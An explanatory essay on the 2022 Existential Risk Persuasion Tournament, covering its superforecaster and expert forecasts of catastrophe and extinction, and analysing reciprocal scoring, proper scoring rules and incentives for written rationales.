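# Reciprocal scoring and the quality of rationales in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

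## The tournament and the problem of scoring forecasts that will not resolve

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held it from June to October 2022. The economist Ezra Karger runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. FRI asked 169 people on an online platform how likely human catastrophe and extinction are over the rest of the century, and offered prizes for good arguments.

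The participants were domain experts and superforecasters. The experts specialized in a risk such as AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. The superforecasters had made unusually accurate forecasts in Tetlock's earlier tournaments, on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost, usually a year or two ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) presents the experts' knowledge of the subject and the superforecasters' record of being right about other subjects as two different claims to know something about the future.

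A forecasting question "resolves" when its answer becomes known and someone can score the forecasts. A question about extinction by 2100 will not resolve for most of a century, so it is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy.

### Who took part

Karger gives the history in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger and Tetlock applied for the grant in summer 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, and people were widely citing its table of estimates for each existential risk, although these were one person's guesses. Many people had also claimed in hindsight that they had foreseen the COVID-19 pandemic. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic record of what a large number of informed people thought about such risks.

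To find experts, the organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asked them to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert on which topic. Karger calls the participants a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project, and does not claim that they represent experts in general. AI specialists outnumbered climate specialists because more questions were about AI. Only about ten participants were nuclear experts.

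The Forecasting Research Institute's posts give different sizes for the two groups. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as does Rose Hadshar's post on the AI forecasts, written with the institute. Bridget Williams's companion post on humanity's long-run future gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as does the institute's post on biological risk. The second version must be right, and the first evidently swaps the figures, because Hadshar's own table counts 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI catastrophe and extinction.

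The make-up of the groups matters more than their exact size. Readers of the full report, commenting under FRI's announcement, noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks selection worked in more than one direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend some 50 hours forecasting them, while three superforecasters declined to join because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts were wrong.

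Those who stayed went through four stages. They first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team looked at other teams' work. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage.

### The questions and the estimates for 2100

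In the recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Tetlock's team promised questions on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war over spans of under three years, about ten years, and thirty years or more. Everyone had to answer the core questions on existential risk, mostly for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024, and could answer the rest as well. A later account by the Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, puts the total at 172 questions, presumably counting each date separately.

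The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to the end of the species. Two of these definitions recur throughout the results:

- A *catastrophe* is an event that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years.
- *Extinction* includes actual extinction and any fall of the world population below 5,000.

Hadshar explains that the organisers left catastrophic risk from pathogens out of the main tournament because FRI's funders worried that public discussion of engineered pathogens could give dangerous people ideas. The organisers asked about this risk in a separate survey afterwards.

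The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows. The rows on a specific cause use experts in that field where the tournament had them.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
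| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but it came from only 29 experts. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was more likely to cause extinction.

The last row of the table shows that the groups agreed almost exactly on asteroids and similar risks, for which the geological record supplies a base rate. The gap therefore can't be explained by experts giving higher probabilities to everything. The groups disagreed on risks with no such record. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to bring their forecasts closer together.

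A survey that FRI ran alongside the tournament gives some reason to distrust the absolute size of all these numbers. Several hundred members of the public first gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, which falls between the two groups in the tournament. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities of rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. When FRI repeated the exercise without the smallest of these comparison figures, several people picked the smallest one left. They may have meant "very unlikely" each time and had no firm number in mind. FRI has not tried this on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, so nobody knows how far their estimates would move. But forecasting tournaments normally penalize bad answers, and a respondent who moves from 2% to one in 30 million faces no penalty for either answer.

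### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, which the organisers can use to decide how much to pay. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best possible expected score by reporting their true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

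Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she reports 0.3, she expects a score of

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21.

If she reports 0.1 instead, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is worse. Reporting 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

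The squaring is what does the work. Under a rule that charged her the plain gap, she would expect 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for reporting zero, so she would do better by lying. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and leaves the incentive as it was.)

FRI could use a standard proper scoring rule for the short-run questions. It put money from its grant in escrow and promised bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy on questions that would have resolved by then. By the time of FRI's later account, only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the next batch resolves in 2030.

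Rewarding forecasters for accuracy once the outcome is known does not work for questions about 2100. The most obvious reason, though not the only one, is the delay. Karger argues that nobody cares today about a ten-dollar bonus due in 2100. Many participants will not be alive to receive it.

Questions about extinction pose a further problem that waiting would not solve. FRI could pay forecasters only if people still existed, in which case humanity would not have gone extinct. A forecaster who cares about the money can therefore ignore the possibility of extinction. Her score whenever she can be paid is *p*², so her best report is zero whatever she believes. A scoring rule that is otherwise proper stops being proper when one of the two outcomes makes payment impossible.

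Very small probabilities are also hard to score. If humanity survives to 2100, the experts' 3% forecast for extinction from AI will earn a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% will earn about 0.00001, while a 50% forecast on a coin toss earns 0.25. The largest disagreement in the tournament would therefore barely affect scores, and survival would not show which group had been right, since both thought it very likely. With hundreds of comparable rare events, one could check whether those given a 3% chance happen about 3% of the time, but extinction provides only one trial.

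### Reciprocal scoring and written rationales

FRI's substitute was *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for how close their number comes to the median forecast of another group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which set out the plan before the tournament began, describes the basic version. The organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's judgments. The organisers can score the prediction as soon as the other team has submitted its answers, even if the question concerns an event decades away. Skill at this task is called *intersubjective accuracy*, as opposed to *objective accuracy*, which is closeness to what happens.

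For each long-run question about existential risk, participants in the tournament gave their own forecast and predicted both the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts, without seeing either group's numbers. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, so a participant who had predicted 0.5% for that group would score better than one who had predicted 5%, and both could be scored without waiting until 2100. The method depends on whose forecasts people have to predict. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that someone asked to guess what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated subject might just say 50%, because that is the answer they would expect the New Yorker to give.

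The headline medians in the table above summarise participants' own long-run forecasts. Karger describes these as unincentivised, with the reward attached to participants' two predictions about other people. Hadshar nevertheless lists incentives among the features that distinguish these forecasts from ordinary expert surveys. That is fair only if predicting what other people will say also improves a person's own estimate.

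The organisers wanted explanations as well as numbers, so participants wrote rationales at every stage. A *rationale* is the written explanation that a forecaster or team gives for a forecast. The rationales and the participants' discussions came to more than five million words. Each team then combined its members' rationales into a shared page. According to Williams, this page gave the strongest argument for the team's median, the reasons for higher and lower figures that the team found plausible, and the main points of disagreement and uncertainty.

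There was a practical reason to collect rationales along with forecasts. Karger and colleagues observe that a forecast of 42% with no explanation frustrates people, and that a policymaker has little reason to act on a number from strangers on the internet. Karger cites a study by Michael Horowitz and co-authors of why the US intelligence community did not adopt crowd forecasts that had proved accurate. Part of the reason was that decision-makers wanted to know the reasoning behind a figure before relying on it.

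Rationales also matter because they are the main evidence left for judging forecasts that will not resolve. They are weaker evidence than outcomes, since a forecaster can be right for bad reasons or wrong despite good ones, and a persuasive explanation can make other people's forecasts less accurate. To guard against such persuasion, the 2022 plan credited an explanation only when it made its readers' forecasts more accurate. That check requires known outcomes, which are not available for the questions about 2100.

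So for the long-run questions, the organisers could reward both accurate predictions of other people's forecasts and explanations that those people found helpful. Consider a participant who has studied AI closely and puts the risk of extinction at 10%. She may predict the superforecasters' median well because she has worked through the arguments that will influence them, or because she has met a few of them and knows that they tend to give low numbers. Her score would be the same either way, so it is unclear whether paying people to predict each other rewards careful argument or guessing what others think.

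## How the tournament rewarded predictions of others and written rationales

Whether the reward favours careful argument or guesswork depends partly on its exact rules. The organisers published one set of rules before the tournament but used a somewhat different set when they ran it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed the basic method in *Reciprocal Scoring*, for questions that nobody can score in the usual way. In January 2022, Karger and colleagues posted a plan for applying it to existential risk, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published as a technical report that March.

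The plan proposes four uses for reciprocal scoring. Two of them, *shadowing* and the *hybrid forecasting-persuasion tournament*, correspond to what FRI paid for later that year. The other two are contests, one in designing informative questions and one in estimating the effects of policies.

### Shadowing

Shadowing pairs each question that will not resolve for years with one that the organisers can score almost at once. Suppose they ask two teams for the chance of some disaster by 2060. Team A answers 2%, which nobody can score for decades, and also predicts that team B's median will be 1%. If team B's median turns out to be 1.5%, the organisers know the same day that team A's prediction of it was off by half a percentage point. In the plan, Karger and colleagues call scoring against what happens the gold standard and scoring against other forecasters the silver standard.

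The organisers expected participants to complain that the two questions were redundant. They reply that the duplication is useful wherever both scores are available. On questions that resolve within a year or two, they can check whether people who predict other teams well also predict events well. If so, that is some reason to trust the silver score on questions about 2060, where it is the only score available.

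The plan also predicts that silver forecasts will stay more accurate than ordinary ones as the horizon lengthens. A forecaster who gets her score tomorrow has more reason to be careful than one who must wait twenty years. Tetlock's earlier work had also found that people make bolder, more theory-driven forecasts when feedback is distant. The graph illustrating this prediction is a projection, and the plan notes that no one yet knows how fast accuracy will decline.

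Both reasons concern effort, which is only part of the problem. A forecaster may work hard on a question about 2060 because she will be scored soon, but her score still depends on how closely she matches what other people believe today. If both teams make the same mistake, both will score well. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

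To test the idea, they planned to keep updating a set of early indicators and then check how closely predictions made in 2022 about other forecasters matched the forecasts of events that people made in 2023 and 2024. The tournament data did not allow this comparison because, as Hadshar notes, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022.

### Explanations that make their readers more accurate

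In the hybrid tournament, teams also show each other their explanations, and each tries to make the other's forecasts more accurate. A team can err by ignoring an explanation that would have made it more accurate or by accepting one that makes it less accurate. Under the plan, incentives should make teams equally keen to avoid both mistakes. A team that persuades its rivals more than they persuade it achieves very little if this makes the rivals less accurate.

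Karger and colleagues worried that a team that favours a carbon tax might exaggerate how fast extreme weather is increasing, knowing that everyone else in the tournament wants the tax too. They hoped that the risk of gaining a reputation for making other people's forecasts worse would deter teams from doing this.

Their formula takes each reader's forecast before reading a rationale (*p*), the change after reading it (Δ), and the outcome (*y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not). The persuasiveness of a rationale *r* is the average fall in squared error over its *N* readers:

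Persuasiveness of *r* = (1/*N*) × the sum over readers of [(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + Δ − *y*)²]

Suppose a reader starts at 30% and a rationale moves her to 20%. If the event does not happen, her squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.04, and the rationale scores 0.05. If the event happens, her error rises from 0.49 to 0.64, and the rationale scores −0.15. The writer's expected score is therefore positive only if the probability of the event is below 25%, the midpoint between the reader's two forecasts.

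Because the score is an average over readers, gains and losses can offset each other. If the same rationale moves a second reader up from 10% to 20% and the event does not happen, he loses 0.03, and the rationale's score drops to 0.01. A rationale that moves everyone to the same figure may score almost nothing even though it helped half of its readers.

The outcome *y* of a question about 2100 is not yet known, but a group's median forecast could replace it in the formula. If the superforecaster median is 10%, the reader who moves from 30% to 20% goes from 20 percentage points away from the median to 10, a gain of 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. The table compares this version with the original formula for several possible moves.

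| Reader moves from 30% to | Gain if the event does not happen | Gain if the event happens | Gain against a median of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.07 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.08 | −0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0.09 | −0.51 | 0.03 |

With the median in the formula, the writer earns the most by moving the reader to 10% and no further. Convincing her that the event is impossible earns no more than moving her halfway to the median. The formula now rewards moving readers towards what the superforecasters already think.

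The harm depends on how accurate the median is. If the event really has a 10% chance, matching the median, the original formula also awards 0.03 on average for the move from 30% to 20%, so the substitution changes only how soon the writer receives the reward. If the real chance is 30%, the reader was already right. The original formula would then deduct 0.01 on average from the writer for misleading her, while the median version would still award 0.03.

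The substitution is only an illustration. The plan's formula uses outcomes, and neither the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results nor Karger's account of the incentives mentions scoring rationales against a median.

### The four stages in 2022

The outline of the tournament that Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris shows what participants could see at each point.

| Stage | Working with | New information | Participants submit |
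|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | None from other participants | First forecasts and rationales |
| 2 | A team of superforecasters only, or of experts only | Teammates' work | Revised forecasts and rationales, and sometimes forecasts on extra questions |
| 3 | A merged team of superforecasters and experts | The work of the other group's members on the team | Revised forecasts and rationales |
| 4 | The same merged team | Other teams' forecasts | Final revisions |

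In the first stage, as planned, everyone made and explained some forecasts alone before any discussion. Karger and colleagues had found that even teams of superforecasters struggle to avoid conforming too much. In the second stage, the expert teams included specialists from all the fields, so an AI specialist might have to explain her reasoning to specialists in pathogens or nuclear war before she met any superforecasters.

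The plan was to assign forecasters to teams at random, so that the teams would differ only by chance. In the later stages, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead sorted people by background and then merged the teams. FRI later described one purpose of the tournament as finding out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. This design suited that purpose because random teams would have had fewer opposing views to exchange.

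But this arrangement made it less clear what an accurate prediction of other people's forecasts meant. Karger describes participants as predicting groups whose forecasts they could not see, which is true of each group as a whole. From the second stage on, though, superforecasters worked with other superforecasters, whose forecasts went into the median they had to predict. One participant, commenting under the announcement, remembered a team of about a dozen people. A dozen forecasts out of 89 give a fair idea of the median. Participants who revised their predictions at this stage could use their teammates as a sample of their own group, but they had no such sample of the other group until the teams merged.

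Participants held their discussions in writing, mostly under anonymous usernames. The same participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one early pandemic forecast and then waiting, often for more than a week, for a response. By then the participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on notes. Another wanted to set up calls because comment threads seemed too slow for such complicated disagreements.

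These delays would make the plan's formula hard to apply even to questions with known outcomes. The formula credits a rationale with any change in a reader's forecast after she reads it, so it needs forecasts from just before and just after. If she changes her forecast two weeks later, having also read several teammates' notes and the news, nobody can tell which of these changed her mind. People who left the tournament provide no second forecast. Karger thinks the experts' higher dropout rate may have caused FRI to underestimate how far people would have changed their minds.

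### Which forecasts earned money

On the long-run questions, FRI paid participants only for their two predictions of other people's forecasts. The plan's version of shadowing would also have scored a participant's own forecast once the question resolved. Because the tournament paid nothing for these forecasts, participants could give unusual or careless ones without losing money.

For shorter-run questions, FRI scored participants' own forecasts against outcomes. Hadshar puts the boundary at 2030, with reciprocal scoring for every later date. Karger divides the questions by subject as well as by date, so it is not entirely clear which method applies to forecasts of extinction by 2030. If FRI scores those against outcomes, a forecaster who cares only about money would do best to answer zero, because nobody could collect a payment after extinction.

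The plan also recommends a logarithmic scoring rule, which Karger and colleagues preferred because errors about rare events barely change the Brier score. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If an event has a true chance of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, her expected Brier score worsens by about 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the penalty for saying 40% for a fair coin. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected penalty for the same error is 0.014, about two-thirds of the penalty for the coin forecast. The logarithmic rule also gives a score of minus infinity to anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen. In his account of the tournament, Karger mentions only a proper scoring rule, which could be either of the two.

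Some scholars would penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, since underestimating is the more dangerous mistake. Karger and colleagues rejected this approach because it would reward forecasters for exaggerating the risk. They would rather give honest estimates to policymakers, who can then decide how cautious to be.

Karger adds that a proper scoring rule encourages accuracy only under some conditions, one of which is that pay rises in step with the score. If only the few best forecasters win anything, someone in the middle of the field may do better by making extreme forecasts and hoping to get lucky, since she earns nothing whether she finishes tenth or last.

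Karger says that participants had an incentive to be close to the other group's forecasts, but closeness can mean several things when the probabilities are very small. The superforecasters' forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%. A guess of 0.01% misses it by 0.37 percentage points and a guess of 5% misses it by 4.62, so the lower guess is much closer in absolute terms. But 0.01% is 38 times too low, while 5% is only about 13 times too high, so the higher guess is closer in relative terms.

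The distance measure also affects what a participant should predict. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a group's median will be 0.1% and a 20% chance that it will be 5%. If FRI scores her on the plain gap between her prediction and the median, her best prediction is 0.1%. If it uses the squared gap, she should say 1.08%, the weighted average of the two possible medians. If it uses the squared gap between logarithms, she should say about 0.22%. The same belief can therefore lead to predictions that differ by a factor of about ten, so such predictions can't be treated as a direct record of what participants thought about each other without knowing which scoring rule applied.

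Scoring predictions by their absolute difference from each group's median would make it more important to predict the experts' forecasts accurately than the superforecasters', because the experts' medians were higher. Predicting double the experts' median of 3% would be an error of 3 percentage points, while predicting double the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would be an error of only 0.38 percentage points. A score based on ratios would penalize both errors equally.

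### The bonuses for rationales

When recruiting, Tetlock's team offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000 each, depending on their engagement and accuracy. It also offered ten $2,000 prizes to people who filled in the application survey, with better odds for those who answered its forecasting questions well. These offers, made before anyone had taken part, do not show how much of the money went to predictions of others or to rationales. One participant, commenting under the announcement, gave the money as a reason for staying, because it rewarded both doing well and carrying on.

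FRI's descriptions of the rationales it wanted are not quite consistent. Hadshar writes in one place that good rationales could win prizes, and in another that FRI designed the process to reward persuasive rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A judge can decide whether a rationale is good by reading it, but must know how readers responded to decide whether it is persuasive. To apply the plan's own standard, greater accuracy, the judge also needs an outcome to compare the forecasts with.

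According to the announcement, the bonuses were for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. It does not specify the amounts, who judged persuasiveness, or a formula for combining the two achievements. The formula could easily change who wins. Suppose one participant scores 0.9 out of 1 for persuasion and 0.2 for predicting others, while a second scores 0.5 for each. The first wins if the scores are added (1.1 to 1.0), but the second wins if they are multiplied (0.25 to 0.18).

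The reason for combining them is clearer. FRI was testing whether intersubjective accuracy is an early sign of whose long-range forecasts are reliable. If it is, the bonus partly replaces the check against outcomes that the plan called for. But that check was meant to show whether each text had improved its readers' forecasts, whereas the bonus depends on whether the writer is good at predicting people. A writer who predicts well can still be paid for a rationale that misleads everyone who reads it.

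On the other hand, the combined bonus leaves more room for dissent than a formula that includes the median. The participant in the earlier example, who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, keeps her credit for predicting others if she correctly predicts that the superforecasters' median will be about 0.4%, and she can still argue for 10% in her rationale. If FRI counted any movement of readers' forecasts as persuasion, she would earn more by raising them towards 10%. A formula based on the median would penalize her for every reader she moved away from the median.

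But she would have some reason not to persuade too many people. If she convinced half the superforecasters, their median would rise above her prediction of 0.4%, and she would lose part of the bonus unless she had foreseen her success and raised her prediction in time. Convincing a few teammates would hardly matter, because a median moves only when people cross from one side of it to the other.

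## The case that reciprocal scoring rewards careful reasoning

Karger and colleagues argue that someone paid to predict the forecasts of careful forecasters will earn the most by studying the question herself. If all she knows about the others is that they are trying to be right, her best guess at their answer is also her best guess at the true answer. A separate argument is that when the others disagree with her, she has to understand their reasons to predict their forecast.

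### A game with three forecasters

In their 2021 paper, Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a game. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, without knowing what the others will say. Each can answer 0 with almost no work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three win a large prize if their answers match, and nothing otherwise.

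If all three answer 0, none of them gains by changing only their own answer, since that would break the match and lose the prize. Everyone answering 0 is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone answering 100 million or 500 million. The organisers can't rule out the lazy answers in advance, because they are running the tournament to find out what figure serious modelling would produce.

Karger and colleagues then suppose that Anna always models the question. Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster works hard, though they need not know who. They also believe that anyone who models the question seriously will reach the same answer. Bob can then match Anna only by doing the modelling himself. Karger and colleagues conclude that the high-effort equilibrium is the only one left.

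That is slightly too strong. Suppose that the prize is $100 each and that modelling costs Bob or Charlie $20 worth of time. With Anna certain to do hers, their gains are:

| | Charlie does the modelling | Charlie answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob does the modelling** | Bob $80, Charlie $80 | Bob −$20, Charlie $0 |
| **Bob answers 0** | Bob $0, Charlie −$20 | Bob $0, Charlie $0 |

If Bob expects Charlie to answer 0, he can't win, so he may as well answer 0 too. Both answering 0 is therefore still an equilibrium. But with Anna there, neither of them gains anything by being lazy any more, and Bob should do the modelling if he thinks there is more than a 20% chance that Charlie will.

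When two teams predict each other's medians, Bob no longer needs his own teammates to work hard. But most of the other team must work hard, and Bob must believe that they will. If Anna is on a team of 50 and the other 49 answer 0, the median is 0 whatever Anna answers.

This is why the method relies on superforecasters, whose records give others a reason to expect good work from them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (November 2021) explains the argument using the idea of a Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they have to coordinate without talking. If all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the Schelling point.

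### Why a larger prize should buy more effort

The game allows only three levels of effort. Karger and colleagues also adapt a model by Myatt and Wallace in which a forecaster can work as much or as little as she likes. She chooses her effort, receives some evidence and submits a forecast. Her payoff, or utility, is

*U* = −α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*)

- θ is the true answer, such as the world's population in 2030, which nobody knows yet.
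- *f* is her forecast, and *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts.
- α is how much she cares about being right for its own sake.
- π is the size of the prize for being close to the others.
- *e* is her effort, and *C*(*e*) is what it costs her. Each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before.

Her evidence is a single estimate, θᵢ, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the truth with variance 1/*e*. Her estimate is right on average, and quadrupling her effort halves its typical error. Other forecasters receive their own estimates, with errors independent of hers. They have no other information about θ, shared or private.

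Once she has her estimate, she has already paid for the effort, so only the two squared terms matter. She finds the best forecast by setting the derivative of her expected payoff to zero:

α(*f* − E[θ]) + π(*f* − E[*f̄*]) = 0

Here E[θ] is what she expects the truth to be, given her estimate, and E[*f̄*] is what she expects the others' average to be. Solving for *f* gives

*f* = (α·E[θ] + π·E[*f̄*]) / (α + π)

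So she reports a weighted average of her best guess about the world and her best guess about the other forecasters. The 2021 paper leaves out the division by α + π, which Karger and colleagues restored in the 2022 plan. Without that division, a forecaster with α = 1 and π = 3 who expected both quantities to be 10 million would report 40 million.

In the formula, a larger prize puts more weight on what she expects the crowd's average to be. Her estimate is her best guess about the truth, so E[θ] = θᵢ. If the others report their estimates honestly, their errors cancel out over a large group and the average is θ. Her best guess about that average is therefore also θᵢ. Both parts of the weighted average are the same, so she reports θᵢ however large the prize is.

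This result depends on forecasters having no shared information. If they had all read the same published estimate, for example, each would have a reason to give it more weight than its accuracy justified.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and as long as α is positive, shared exaggeration is not. Suppose all the forecasters add 10 million to their estimates because they expect everyone else to. If α = 1 and π = 9, our forecaster does best to add only 9 million, because a tenth of the weight is still on the truth. If everyone does the same, the best response falls to 8.1 million, and further rounds of this reasoning bring it down towards zero. A larger prize slows the process. With π = 99, the first round reduces the exaggeration only to 9.9 million. If α were zero, everyone adding 10 million would also be an equilibrium, so caring about the truth plays the same role in this model as Anna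 does in the game.

The prize affects how hard she works. When everyone reports honestly, her expected squared distance from the truth is 1/*e*, and so is her expected squared distance from the others' average. Her expected payoff is therefore

−(α + π)/*e* − *C*(*e*)

A larger π means that she loses more when she makes errors, so she has more reason to work for better evidence. For example, if α = 1 and effort costs *e*²/2, her best level of effort is the cube root of 1 + π. She makes 1 unit of effort with no prize, 2 units with a prize of 7 and 3 units with a prize of 26. In the 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues say that forecasters should invest effort in proportion to what they gain from finding accurate answers. Effort also rises with the gain in this example, but much more slowly than in proportion to it.

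Organisers can't easily make people care more about the truth, but they can change π. The model assumes that a bigger prize doesn't affect α, but some psychologists have found that paying people for a task makes them less interested in it. Karger and colleagues agree with researchers who think that rewards increase interest when people see them as recognition of an achievement.

### What the incentive implies for rationales

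In the model, effort improves the forecast, and forecasters don't have to write anything down. Rationales become useful because organisers can't observe effort directly. To discourage laziness, Karger and colleagues suggest requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions. They also suggest a competition within each team, with outside judges rating rationales for creativity, logical rigour and factual accuracy. A rationale can describe the modelling behind a forecast, but someone who guessed has to make up an explanation. If the argument about effort is right, a larger prize should lead to rationales with more evidence and more careful calculations.

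Sharing reasons also helps with a weakness in the incentive. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language few people know will earn more by ignoring it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team sharing information freely is unlikely to miss such an article. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a team of a dozen, about the size one participant remembered from 2022, the chance is 28%. Whoever finds the article still has to explain to the rest of the team why it matters.

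### Predicting people who disagree

In the model, forecasters are all trying to find the same answer, and their average should be close to it. A participant who relied on it in 2022 would have predicted the same median for superforecasters and experts. But the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%, so no single figure could be close to both. To predict both medians, she would have needed some idea of why the groups disagreed.

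The participant who puts this risk at 10% might get there by multiplying an 80% chance that someone builds a dangerously powerful AI by 2100, a 25% chance that it then escapes human control, and a 50% chance that it goes on to kill nearly everyone. To work out what the superforecasters will say, she has to ask which of these steps they would doubt. If they thought the three probabilities were 50%, 5% and 15%, they would arrive at about 0.38%. If they agreed with her about the first two steps but put the last at 2%, they would arrive at 0.4%. Either version gives her a good prediction, so her score wouldn't show whether she had found the real disagreement, but looking for it would make her consider their reasons.

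In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a more direct test of such understanding, the *ideological Turing test*, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. According to EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test*, a person passes by stating opposing views as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold them. Matuschak's *Ideological Turing test* quotes the passage that provoked Caplan, in which the economist Paul Krugman said that liberals can explain the conservative view coherently because they listen to conservatives. Caplan's test is a way to check such claims.

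Reciprocal scoring resembles a numerical version of the test. A written statement can show that someone knows the other side's reasons, but not that they know how much weight the other side gives them. Reciprocal scoring uses a prediction of the other side's probability, which depends on those weights but doesn't include the reasons.

### Four schools of thought on China

Tetlock had already worked on a project that tried to connect reasons to probabilities. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, interviewed 15 experts on US–China relations and read the work of many more. They sorted these opinions into four schools by how aggressive each thought China's intentions were and how strong it thought China's capabilities were. They summarised each school in an 800-word essay, cut that to 80 words, and estimated the probabilities its members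 would give to five possible futures. They estimated that the school most worried about China would give a 70% chance of China matching US military strength, and that the least worried school would give 10%.

Scoblic and colleagues next asked how these forecasts would have differed if the United States had pressed Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defences. They estimated that the most worried school would have put the chance of China lashing out militarily within ten years at 32%, instead of 39%. The small difference surprised them, since this school is the keenest on strengthening Taiwan's defences. They suggest that working through a view in this way can reveal implications its holders haven't noticed.

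Scoblic and colleagues did not score anyone, and all the probabilities were their own estimates of what other people believed. It was Karger and colleagues who described the project as a guided variant of reciprocal scoring, in which the best forecasters would be those who could predict each school's predictions. Guided forecasters are told which points of view to consider, while those using the ordinary method have to find these themselves. Karger and colleagues expect guidance to help less sophisticated forecasters and make mistakes easier to trace, but to burden very good forecasters with unnecessary procedure. The 2022 tournament was partly guided. It told participants which two groups to predict but defined the groups by background, so participants still had to find out what each group believed.

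The China project also shows that understanding an argument doesn't always tell you what probability the writer has in mind. Scoblic and colleagues cite the China scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro, who wrote that it was time to take seriously the possibility of China soon using force against Taiwan. A reader could follow her argument perfectly and still not know whether she meant 10% or 40%. A tournament participant might likewise lose money by mispredicting the forecast of a group whose reasons they understood well.

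Tetlock later suggested giving this kind of work to AI. Marginal Revolution's *Tetlock on Testing Grand Theories with AI* (2024) reports his proposal to have large language models reconstruct how each school of thought in international relations saw the world around 1990. Researchers would first make sure the models could pass ideological Turing tests for each school. The models would then try to produce the forecasts that follow most naturally from each school's ideas.

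### Whether passing the test shows understanding

Psychologists ran an experiment much like the ideological Turing test long before Caplan named it. Econlib describes a 1972 study in which Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked student hawks and doves on the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. Each group rejected more of the statements meant to represent its own side when the other side had written them.

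Imitators have done better in more recent experiments. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a study with 1,648 participants in which Democrats and Republicans wrote 100-word statements explaining why they belonged to one party or the other. Some told the truth and others pretended to belong to the opposing party, and both sides could imitate the other convincingly.

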